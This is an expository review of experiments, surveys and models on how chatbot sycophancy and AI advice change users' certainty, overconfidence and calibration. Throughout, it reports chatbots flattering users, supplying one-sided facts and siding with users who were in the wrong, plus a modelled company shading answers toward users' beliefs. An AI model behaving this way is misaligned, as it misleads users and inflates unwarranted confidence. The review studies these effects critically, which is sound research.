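Outside sources help only if people use them at the right time. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to seem as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers closer to what the user already believes. If users check all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating how much its answers differ from that belief. So someone who checks only surprising answers may miss the errors that make them more confident.

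In the marble example, average belief stays still while confidence rises, but feedback may also move a whole group in one direction. In one simulation in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a group's average credence that Barack Obama was a good president rose from 0.5 to 0.89, and the group became very confident.

Some evidence of mutual reinforcement comes from outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people who had expressed delusional beliefs. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but the logs can't show what these people would have believed without the chatbot.

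## Experiments on opinions: what chatbots do to certainty

In the models, a simulated user becomes certain of a view because the chatbot picks evidence that suits that view. Experiments can test whether the same happens to real people. In most experiments on opinions, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that treat their views in different ways, then compare how the groups rate their opinions and their certainty.

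### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The researchers gave the chatbot no special instructions for the first group, told it to validate and affirm the person's view for the second, and told it to question that view and suggest other perspectives for the third. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the chat, everyone rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of their attitude. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics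 of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while conversations with the disagreeable chatbots lowered both. Because extremity and certainty changed together, these results don't show that a chatbot can raise certainty without changing an opinion. People with more extreme opinions tend to be more certain anyway, so some of the added certainty may have come with the change in opinion.

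The chatbot without special instructions is the closest to what people use at home. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, who discuss this research in their own paper, standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, and the instructed ones changed them only some of the time.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), separated two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts and validation. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the person's view. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots the same way. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the chat.

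This result fits the Bayesian accounts, in which selected evidence misleads a user who takes it for a fair sample. Participants probably made this mistake, since they saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The result also suggests that removing a chatbot's compliments but not its selection of facts would make it less pleasant to use, with little effect on users' certainty.

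### Who was in the right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied disputes between people rather than politics. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

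The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the writer in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported the writer's actions or agreed with the readers that the writer was wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they were "in the right" and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the average rating after a sycophantic reply minus the average after a critical one.

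| Experiment | People | "In the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people already had a settled view of their own quarrel, but one conversation still made a difference of about 25% in how right they felt. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

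People also trusted the sycophantic model more. They rated its competence 6 to 8% higher than the critical model's and its integrity 6 to 9% higher, and they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Neither a warm style nor the label giving a reply's source made a detectable difference to how right people felt. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Sycophantic replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which matches what Rathje and colleagues found about perceived bias.

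These experiments had no neutral group. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, participants often read them as approval. The 1.04-point gap could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people more certain they were right, that the critical one made them less certain, or both.

The rating also mixes stance with certainty. Someone who marks 5 out of 7 may be sure that they were slightly in the right, or may half suspect that they were entirely in the right. The average in the live chat rose from roughly 4.2 to 5.2. Both figures are close to the midpoint of 4, so some people may have changed their verdict while others became more convinced of the one they had. The paper calls the result a rise in "conviction", which is reasonable in everyday language, but showing how much of the rise was in certainty would require a separate question about certainty.

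### Changes of strength and changes of side

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish people who change sides from people who only become more or less convinced. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions taken from an online debate forum. For each one, they set a slider between 0 and 100, read a short AI response and set the slider again. They could not choose 50, so they had to take a side.

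The paper uses two measures. A "belief switch" happens when the second rating is on the other side of 50 from the first. The "belief shift" is the distance moved towards the AI's side:

belief shift = a × (second rating − first rating)

Here, a is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose someone starts at 70. If the AI supports the statement and they move to 85, the shift is 15. If the AI opposes it and they move to 55, the shift is also 15. Neither move counts as a switch, but a move from 70 to 40 after an opposing response is both a shift of 30 and a switch.

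Across both kinds of statement, people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases. In another 28.7%, they already agreed with the AI and moved further toward its side, and in 9.0% they disagreed and moved closer without crossing the middle. Counting only changes of side would therefore have missed movement toward the AI in 37.7% of cases. Some of this movement is probably noise. In 19.3% of cases people moved away from the AI's side, often because they had misread which side it was on, and no group rated the statements twice without seeing a response, for comparison.

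The researchers also varied how much detail the responses contained and how confident they sounded. Detailed responses gave at least two citations, two facts and two statistics. They produced more switches and larger shifts than brief ones. Hedged responses used phrases such as "I'm not sure", confident ones used words such as "undoubtedly", and neutral ones used neither. The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after confident ones. People were also more likely to switch after neutral responses than after hedged ones, but the difference in switching between confident and hedged responses was not significant.

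Wu and colleagues conclude that an assertive tone can strengthen or weaken a belief without reversing it. A simpler explanation is that confident responses may be less persuasive than neutral ones, by an amount that shows up on a 100-point measure but not on a yes-or-no one. That would still be a good reason to use the finer measure.

The slider recorded credence for factual claims, but for opinions it measured stance, from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can change how strongly people agree or disagree without switching them to the other side, but it doesn't show whether they become more or less certain.

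### Strongly held opinions

In *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), Velez and Liu measured stance and certainty separately in a series of experiments. They asked Americans to name a political issue they cared deeply about and say where they stood. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, turned each answer into a statement for participants to rate from 1 to 7 and wrote arguments about it. Participants read these arguments but did not have a conversation.

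In the first experiment, 1,782 people read four arguments for their own position, four against it or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts. Beforehand, the researchers asked some to set their feelings aside and focus on whether each argument was true, and the rest to focus on what it meant to them given their existing beliefs. Stance hardly differed between the groups. Among people thinking from their own beliefs, those who read a mixture were 0.88 points less certain, out of 100, than those who read only supporting arguments. Certainty hardly differed among people focusing on truth.

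The second experiment measured certainty with Petrocelli and colleagues' seven questions about clarity and correctness, with at least a week between the first and second ratings. Stance again hardly changed, but this time the people whose certainty changed were those focusing on truth. Among them, those who read opposing arguments ended up 0.17 points less certain on a 9-point scale than those who read supporting ones, and those who read a mixture ended up 0.18 points less certain. The differences were larger on issues where these people had no strong opinion, at 0.52 and 0.39 points, and the mixture also changed their stance.

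So people's certainty can change when their stance does not, even for opinions they have held for years. But the changes on these core issues were about a tenth of a standard deviation, and they appeared under different instructions in the two experiments, so they are weak evidence about the effect of any particular kind of argument.

The third experiment found the reverse. About 2,000 people signed up, and those in the final analysis read either a passionate but civil rebuttal of their position or an unrelated news item. The rebuttal lowered agreement with their original position by 0.51 points out of 7, while certainty on the seven questions stayed the same. Perhaps people moved to a slightly milder opinion and were just as sure of it.

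All of these experiments left little room for measured certainty to rise. In the first, average certainty before reading anything was 97 out of 100, and 71% of people had already chosen 100. In the second, the average on the seven questions was 8.41 out of 9, and 45% were at the top. Anyone at the top can report becoming less certain but not more. Velez and Liu found that people who read only supporting arguments mostly stayed where they were or became slightly more moderate, but this isn't strong evidence against the findings of Rathje and colleagues because so many people started at or near the top of the scale.

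To get around this, the last two experiments asked people how willing they were to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it. GPT-3 now wrote hostile attacks, one of which called the person's proposal "absolutely absurd". In the fourth experiment, these attacks made people more willing to do both. In the fifth, a hostile attack made people more willing to make sacrifices but no more willing to speak up, and a civil counterargument made them less willing to speak up. These questions measure commitment, not certainty, but the results suggest that a disagreeable chatbot would not always make people less sure. The one in Rathje and colleagues' experiments questioned people's beliefs and lowered their certainty, but one that attacked its users might have raised it.

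### More certain of a different choice

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatting with a mildly sycophantic chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, but also made them more certain that they had decided well. The way the researchers measured certainty helps explain how both could happen.

Each person completed ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or nothing. They then made their decision either straight away, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

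After deciding how much to send, participants answered two questions about certainty. In the $3 task, they first said how certain they were that their best decision was within ten cents of the amount they had chosen. They then said how certain they were that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below it, or the reverse. After the chat, someone who had leaned towards sending little might send $1.20 instead of 60 cents, and be more certain of $1.20 than they would have been of 60 cents.

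After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions did not become more confident in opposite answers to the second question. The gap between them changed by −0.05 standard deviations, which was not significant. So the added certainty was about the final choice, not the side they had started on. Researchers who asked only "How certain are you?" would have recorded a rise and might have mistaken it for entrenchment.

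Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related areas, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's views further apart. It did so in only one of the 30 tasks, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and that effect was marginally significant. In ten tasks, it brought people's views closer together.

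### Why the results differ

The degree of sycophancy explains part of the difference. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, 62% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77% and opinions no longer converged, though they did not move apart. Rathje and colleagues found their effects with chatbots instructed to take a side. Together, the two papers suggest that ordinary chatbots push opinions apart less than instructed ones do.

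But ordinary chatbots aren't neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026, and every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Their other chatbot, which told people they were wrong, was the unusual one.

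The choice of comparison also affects what people seem to prefer. In studies by Rathje and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred sycophantic chatbots to chatbots that disagreed. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared moderate sycophancy with more of it, people found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so they may like agreement only up to a point.

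How much a chatbot can teach its user probably matters more than either. Someone estimating a tax bill needs to know how tax bands work, and a chatbot can explain this whichever way the person leans. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, opinions converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing points and stated more objective facts. Most people asked about gun control or abortion have already heard the main arguments. In a personal quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so its agreement tells them almost nothing new about who was right. That may be why the live chats in Cheng and colleagues' experiment moved people so readily in whichever direction the chatbot took.

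The content of a chatbot's reply seems to matter more than its tone. One-sided facts changed people's certainty in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, while a warm style made no detectable difference in Cheng and colleagues' first. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting points was a better predictor of how far people converged than the chatbot's agreement with them, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. Cheng and colleagues also observed that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The agreement between the three papers is more persuasive because they measured different outcomes. An evaluation that scored only a chatbot's tone would miss most of what they found.

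The studies also differed in how long participants had held their opinions. A participant deciding how to split $3 had formed an opinion a minute earlier, while three-quarters of Velez and Liu's participants had held theirs for more than four years. A short chat can move a new opinion much more easily, and certainty about a new opinion also has more room to rise on the scale.

The psychology experiments on perceived thoroughness suggest that spending more time on a decision could make people more certain whatever the chatbot told them, but this explanation remains untested. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group did not chat, so people who chatted also spent about three more minutes on the decision. The researchers found no link between time spent chatting and convergence, but they looked at choices, not certainty. A control group that spent three minutes writing alone about the decision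 would help to settle this.

### When there is no right answer

The main limit of research on opinions is that it can show whether an AI persuades people, but not whether it makes them more accurate. In Wu and colleagues' study, reading the AI's responses raised people's agreement with it from 63.3% to 80.0% on factual claims and from 50.0% to 65.2% on opinions. The AI always gave the correct answer on factual claims, so the first increase was also an increase in accuracy. On opinions, the researchers had it take each side equally often regardless of merit, so the second increase, though almost as large, shows only that the AI was persuasive.

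If a supporter of gun control becomes more certain after a chat, nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much of the increase was justified, so the increase isn't by itself evidence of miscalibration. Tests that don't require a right answer, such as checking whether a chatbot makes people on opposite sides equally sure, can provide some of that evidence.

Rathje and colleagues use the word "overconfidence" in their title, and one of their findings comes closer to showing it. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The study assigned chatbots at random, so these people were no more intelligent on average than the others, and a brief chat about politics can't have made them so. Their higher ratings therefore had no basis in the traits themselves. Strictly, this is overplacement only if they had not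 been underrating themselves before.

Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had correct answers. On these, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and raised certainty by 0.16. These numbers cannot be compared directly to tell whether certainty grew faster than accuracy, because the first is relative to how much people's accuracy varies and the second to how much their certainty varies. Finding out whether people became overconfident would require comparing how sure they were that the correct answer lay within their chosen range with how often it did.

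## Experiments on questions with a right answer: confidence against accuracy

Experiments on questions with a right answer can show whether an AI widens the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. In many of these experiments, researchers make sure the AI gives some wrong answers, either by choosing questions it gets wrong or by instructing it to answer incorrectly. If the AI were usually right, following its advice would be sensible, and the researchers could not tell whether people were following it blindly.

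### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make something up. The model in these experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

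The main outcome was how often people suspended judgment, either by leaving a question blank or by saying "I don't know". In the first experiment, 314 people either worked alone or could send each question to the model. People working alone suspended judgment on 36% of questions, and people with access to the AI did so on 6%. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded answers. The researchers recorded three of the model's answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked for advice. In this experiment, people working alone suspended judgment on 44% of questions, and people with access to the AI did so on 3%.

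In the third experiment, 812 people also rated how confident they were in their answer, from 0 to 100, after each question. The researchers told half of them that they would gain 10 cents for each right answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one and get nothing for declining to answer.

| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment suspended | 17.3% | 1.4% | 21.1% | 1.8% |
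| Right answers | 27.6% | 10.0% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Confidence minus right answers | 2 points | 66 points | 4 points | 56 points |

The last row follows from the two rows above it and is not in the paper. Without payment, people working alone were overconfident by about 2 points, and people with access to the AI by about 66.

These gaps are approximate because people did not rate their confidence as a probability, and they also gave a rating when they declined to answer. If they rated those cases at zero, their confidence in the answers they attempted without AI would average about 36. About 33% of those answers were right, so the gap would still be small. With AI, hardly anyone declined, so this adjustment would make almost no difference.

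People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right in total. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, some of them must have missed questions they would have got right alone. The advice may also have supplied some of their few right answers, because one of the three recorded answers about the turtle was "green", which the researchers accepted as correct.

With equal gains and losses, answering pays on average only if someone has a better than even chance of being right. Judging by the averages in the table, a person without AI would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions, and a person with AI about 38 cents. Payment made people ask for advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six, down from 5.4) and get more answers right, but it did not make them suspend judgment significantly more often.

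People working alone had suspended judgment less than in the first two experiments, possibly because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess. The fourth experiment therefore dropped the ratings and reminded people of the payment before every question. Payment raised suspension of judgment from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as search engines' AI summaries often do. Payment raised suspension from 1% to 7% among people who saw these answers, but their accuracy was still only 14%, compared with 27% for people working alone.

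The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on judgment suspension, but none of the three experiments with payment supported this. People with AI could doubt its advice when mistakes cost them money. The sums were small, though, and larger ones might have brought judgment suspension among people with AI closer to the level of people working alone.

### Right and wrong advice on reasoning puzzles

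Because Step 3.5 Flash was nearly always wrong, those experiments can't show how good advice affects confidence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people both good and bad advice in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each person tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

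Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

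At the end, people rated their overall confidence in their answers. The average was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so people with access to it solved only roughly 51% of the puzzles, about 5 points more than people without it. Their confidence was about 12 points higher, so by this measure the chatbot increased overconfidence from about 20 points to about 26. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

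In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after every puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles and had to solve the other one alone. Shaw and Nave report a single average confidence for the puzzles with the chatbot, because confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

| | Puzzles solved | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
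| No chatbot | 53% | 78% | 25 points |
| Chatbot right | 74% | about 82% | about 8 points |
| Chatbot wrong | 38% | about 82% | about 45 points |

Averaged across the two kinds of advice, overconfidence with the chatbot was about 26 points, almost the same as without it. The chatbot had little effect on this average because it raised accuracy as well as confidence. Most of the overconfidence was present without any AI, much as people in the rule-discovery task were overconfident before the chatbot chose any evidence.

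The chatbot's errors weakened the match between confidence and accuracy much more on particular puzzles. A wrong answer from the chatbot made people much less likely to be right, yet they felt about as sure as they did after a right one. Their confidence still tracked accuracy somewhat, as each extra 10 points of confidence on puzzles with a chatbot went with 22% higher odds of being right.

About half of the people in this experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group, and solved 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 31%. The same people got both the payment and the feedback, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

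### Estimated scores and confidence in single answers

The errors in the next two experiments were ChatGPT's own. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. People using AI had to send ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least one message about each problem. On its own, ChatGPT solved an average of 13.65 problems.

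In the first experiment of *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a 2026 journal article, 246 people using ChatGPT solved an average of 12.98 problems and estimated that they had solved 16.50. In earlier research, people solved an average of 9.45 of the same problems without AI, about 3.5 fewer. The researchers concluded that AI improves performance but leads people to overestimate it. Koch (2026) treats the article as the central study in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment. His chart of the findings shows AI widening the gap between people's scores and their estimates.

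The second experiment doesn't support that part of the chart. It had 452 participants, including its own group without AI, and the researchers offered everyone extra money for an accurate estimate.

| | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 |
| Estimated score | 13.62 | 17.13 |
| Overestimation | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 77.6 | 86.0 |
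| Average confidence in wrong answers | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People overestimated their scores by almost four points with or without ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT raised their scores and their estimates by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of bias in self-assessment. In the first experiment, they estimated more bias among people using AI than in the earlier research, but in the second they found no clear difference between the groups.

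The results differ for confidence in single answers, which people rated on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain". Weighting the averages in the table by the share of right and wrong answers gives an overall confidence of about 75 without ChatGPT and 85 with it. The groups got 49% and 67% of the problems right, so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 27 points without ChatGPT and 18 points with it. The ratings were not probabilities, so neither gap is a precise measure of overconfidence. But the comparison suggests that ChatGPT raised accuracy more than it raised confidence.

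The same experiment suggests that ChatGPT did not change how much people overestimated their scores but reduced their overconfidence in individual answers. People's confidence was equally poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in both groups, with an area under the ROC curve only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

People may have overestimated their scores with ChatGPT because they overestimated its ability. After the first experiment, they guessed on average that it would have solved about 17 or 18 of the problems on its own, about four more than it did. (The average is imprecise because a few people apparently entered numbers above 20.) They also thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, so they believed it had added about five points to their score. Comparison with earlier research suggests it added about 3.5.

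In both experiments, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. Fernandes and colleagues asked people in the first experiment how they had used the chatbot, and 59% described relying on it heavily, for instance by pasting in the questions and accepting its answers.

### How an AI's confidence passes to users

Some AI systems state how sure they are of each answer. This should help people decide when to rely on them, but it can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested this with 270 people, who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and working hours. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone.

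The AI was a statistical classifier, not a chatbot. It got 80% of its 40 predictions right and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated. In the middle stage, for each case, people gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's prediction. Any influence the AI had on these ratings therefore came from its output on earlier cases.

People's average confidence moved closer to 80.4% when they worked with the AI. The distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations, and after they went back to working alone, it was still 0.30 smaller than at the start. Their accuracy did not change significantly between stages, averaging about 64% without the AI's help. For example, someone who was right 64% of the time and raised their confidence from 70% to 76% would have gone from 6 to 12 points overconfident. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*,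 which discusses this experiment, the shift made calibration worse for the majority, who were already overconfident.

The effect was weaker among participants who learned after each case whether they had been right. By the last stage, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start, while the change persisted among participants without feedback. The AI's role made no clear difference, whether it advised the person, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while the person watched.

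One weakness is that everyone worked with the same AI. No group made all 120 predictions alone, so practice could explain some of the change. A stronger test would show different people the same predictions with different levels of confidence.

### A cautious AI that improved calibration

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports a test of this kind. The 300 novices in its blood-cell experiment, who were badly overconfident at first, practised with a classifier that was right about 94% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions, all of which made the same predictions:

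- The original version gave cautious probabilities. The researchers had trained it on human probability judgments, so it expressed a human level of certainty and was much less sure than its accuracy warranted.
- The recalibrated version gave probabilities that matched its accuracy, which meant that many of them were close to 0% or 100%.
- The categorical version said only whether the cell was cancerous.

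Everyone then judged new cells without the AI. Reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration error, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among people who had seen the cautious version but hardly changed in the other two groups. The share of extreme answers (probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90%) among people who had seen the cautious version also fell, from almost half to less than 40%.

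Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them. Discrimination improved slightly among people who had seen the cautious version, but not clearly more than in the other groups. Those who had seen it seem mainly to have learned to be less sure in general, which was still useful. Their average reliability and resolution imply that their Brier score fell from about 0.255 to 0.223, so they did better than someone who always answers 50%.

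This result and Li and colleagues' are both consistent with a tendency to copy an AI's level of confidence. In the income task, the AI's confidence was too high for people who were right only 64% of the time. In the cell task, the cautious AI's confidence was closer to what novices could justify. If so, whether copying helps depends on how confident people should be, and the same cautious AI might make an underconfident expert less well calibrated. The experiment included only novices, so it did not test this.

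Cautious probabilities also understate how likely the AI's prediction is to be right, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to follow its prediction about a particular cell. The paper acknowledges that the probability that best helps someone decide now conflicts with the one that best teaches them to judge alone later. An AI developer could perhaps avoid this conflict by using cautious probabilities only when training people.

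Chatbots mostly express confidence through wording and detail, not percentages. Koch describes a 301-person experiment from *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), by Steyvers and colleagues. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model can have information about which of its answers are doubtful that its explanations do not convey, and the paper's title refers to this gap. Koch adds that stating the model's confidence in numbers can partly reduce overreliance.

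That experiment measured people's confidence in the model's answers. Koch suggests that fluent explanations also make people feel they understand a topic better, because following an explanation is hard to tell from understanding the subject. This seems plausible, but testing it would require asking people to explain the topic or answer new questions without the AI.

### Conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also make people less sure of something false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds, while a control group discussed something unrelated.

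People rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), so the ratings worked much like credences. The average rating fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later. Only about a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint. Most of the others still leaned towards the theory but were less sure of it.

Two checks suggest that the chatbot did more than spread general doubt. It did not lower belief in real conspiracies, and a professional fact-checker rated nearly all of its sampled claims as true. Boissin and colleagues (2025) later found a similar fall in belief when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in AI.

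In experiments that Costello and colleagues reported in 2026, GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. An evaluation that recorded only the size of the change would score the two cases about the same, so telling them apart would require recording whether the theory was true.

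### What planted errors show about everyday use

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond when an AI is wrong, but not how often AIs are wrong in ordinary use. The 66-point gap in the film experiment shows how overconfident people can become when an AI is nearly always wrong and they have no way of knowing. It isn't an estimate of how overconfident chatbot users are in general.

Even the film questions would give different results with better models. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to three leading chatbots. All three failed to identify the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right. GPT-5.5 got five of the six right, according to the researchers' list of acceptable answers. People who followed its advice would have done much better than people working alone, and saying "I don't know" less often would have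 been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether judgment suspension falls as far when the AI is usually right.

The results from Shaw and Nave allow a rough estimate of how overconfidence depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose people always behaved as they did in the third experiment. They would be about 82% confident whatever the advice, and would solve 74% of the puzzles when the AI was right and 38% when it was wrong:

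| How often the AI is right | Puzzles solved | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 45 points |
| 50% | 56% | 26 points |
| 80% | 67% | 15 points |
| 95% | 73% | 10 points |

Without the chatbot, people were 25 points overconfident. On these assumptions, any AI that was right more than about 54% of the time would make people less overconfident on average. This fits the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, where ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time and the gap between confidence and accuracy in single answers was smaller when people used it.

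Although the average would improve, people using an AI that was right 95% of the time would still be about 45 points overconfident on the other 5% of puzzles. In everyday use, the main problem may therefore be poor discrimination, since people can't tell which of an AI's answers to doubt. The harm would also depend on the topic, because a wrong answer about a film is almost harmless, but one about a drug dose could be dangerous even if such errors were rare.

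People would probably behave differently as AI improved, so these figures are only illustrative. They might follow an AI more often after seeing it get many answers right, which would make them more accurate overall but less likely to notice an error. Research on older automated systems, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, found that people check automation less as they come to trust it. If the same is true of AI, experiments with short sessions may understate how readily experienced users accept the occasional wrong answer.

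The participants' confidence may have been reasonable. Someone whose chatbot at home is right about three-quarters of the time on obscure questions would have good reason to be 76% confident in its answer about a turtle. The researchers chose questions on which that reasoning fails. Juslin and colleagues made a similar objection to quizzes full of surprising facts. But this is at most a partial defence, because many participants got questions wrong that they could have answered correctly without help.

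Relying too little on AI also does more harm as its answers improve. Koch describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to ignore AI advice they should have accepted. An intervention that made people doubt every answer from a chatbot might make them less confident in its errors but also less accurate overall.

Researchers could get closer to everyday use by drawing questions at random from those people ask chatbots and letting a current chatbot make its own mistakes. But this design needs many participants. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, someone who answers 20 questions will see only one error on average, too few to measure how that person responds to errors. A study of 1,000 people would record about 1,000 errors, enough to measure the average response. Planting a few errors among mostly right answers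 would require fewer people and still give participants a realistic reason to trust the chatbot.

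## Surveys, case reports and records of real use

Most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, and the researchers usually chose the topic. At home, people may talk to a chatbot for months about whatever matters to them. Surveys, medical records and chat logs cover this kind of use, but they measure confidence less well.

### The Global Dialogues survey

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* is based on seven rounds of questions and online discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the project's summary, 44.5% of people reported "feeling more certain about beliefs after interacting with AI", and 4.8% reported feeling less certain. The project's review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, gives the first figure as 47%.

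The project works with Prolific, a platform where people sign up for paid online studies, and its sessions last 15 to 60 minutes. Its participants probably use technology more than most people do, although the project describes its sample as globally representative.

The index concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media, because people were about three times less likely to say that AI made them doubt their views. If the figure for AI is 4.8%, the figure for social media would be around 14%. But causing less doubt doesn't necessarily mean making people more certain. People also use the two for different things. Someone who asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle has little reason to doubt their views afterward, while someone who reads political arguments on social media will meet people who disagree.

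These answers can't show whether people learned something or became overconfident. AI made people more confident both in the film experiment and on the law school admission problems, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 64 points in the first and shrank by about 9 in the second. If a survey had asked both groups whether AI had made them more certain, they could have given the same answer.

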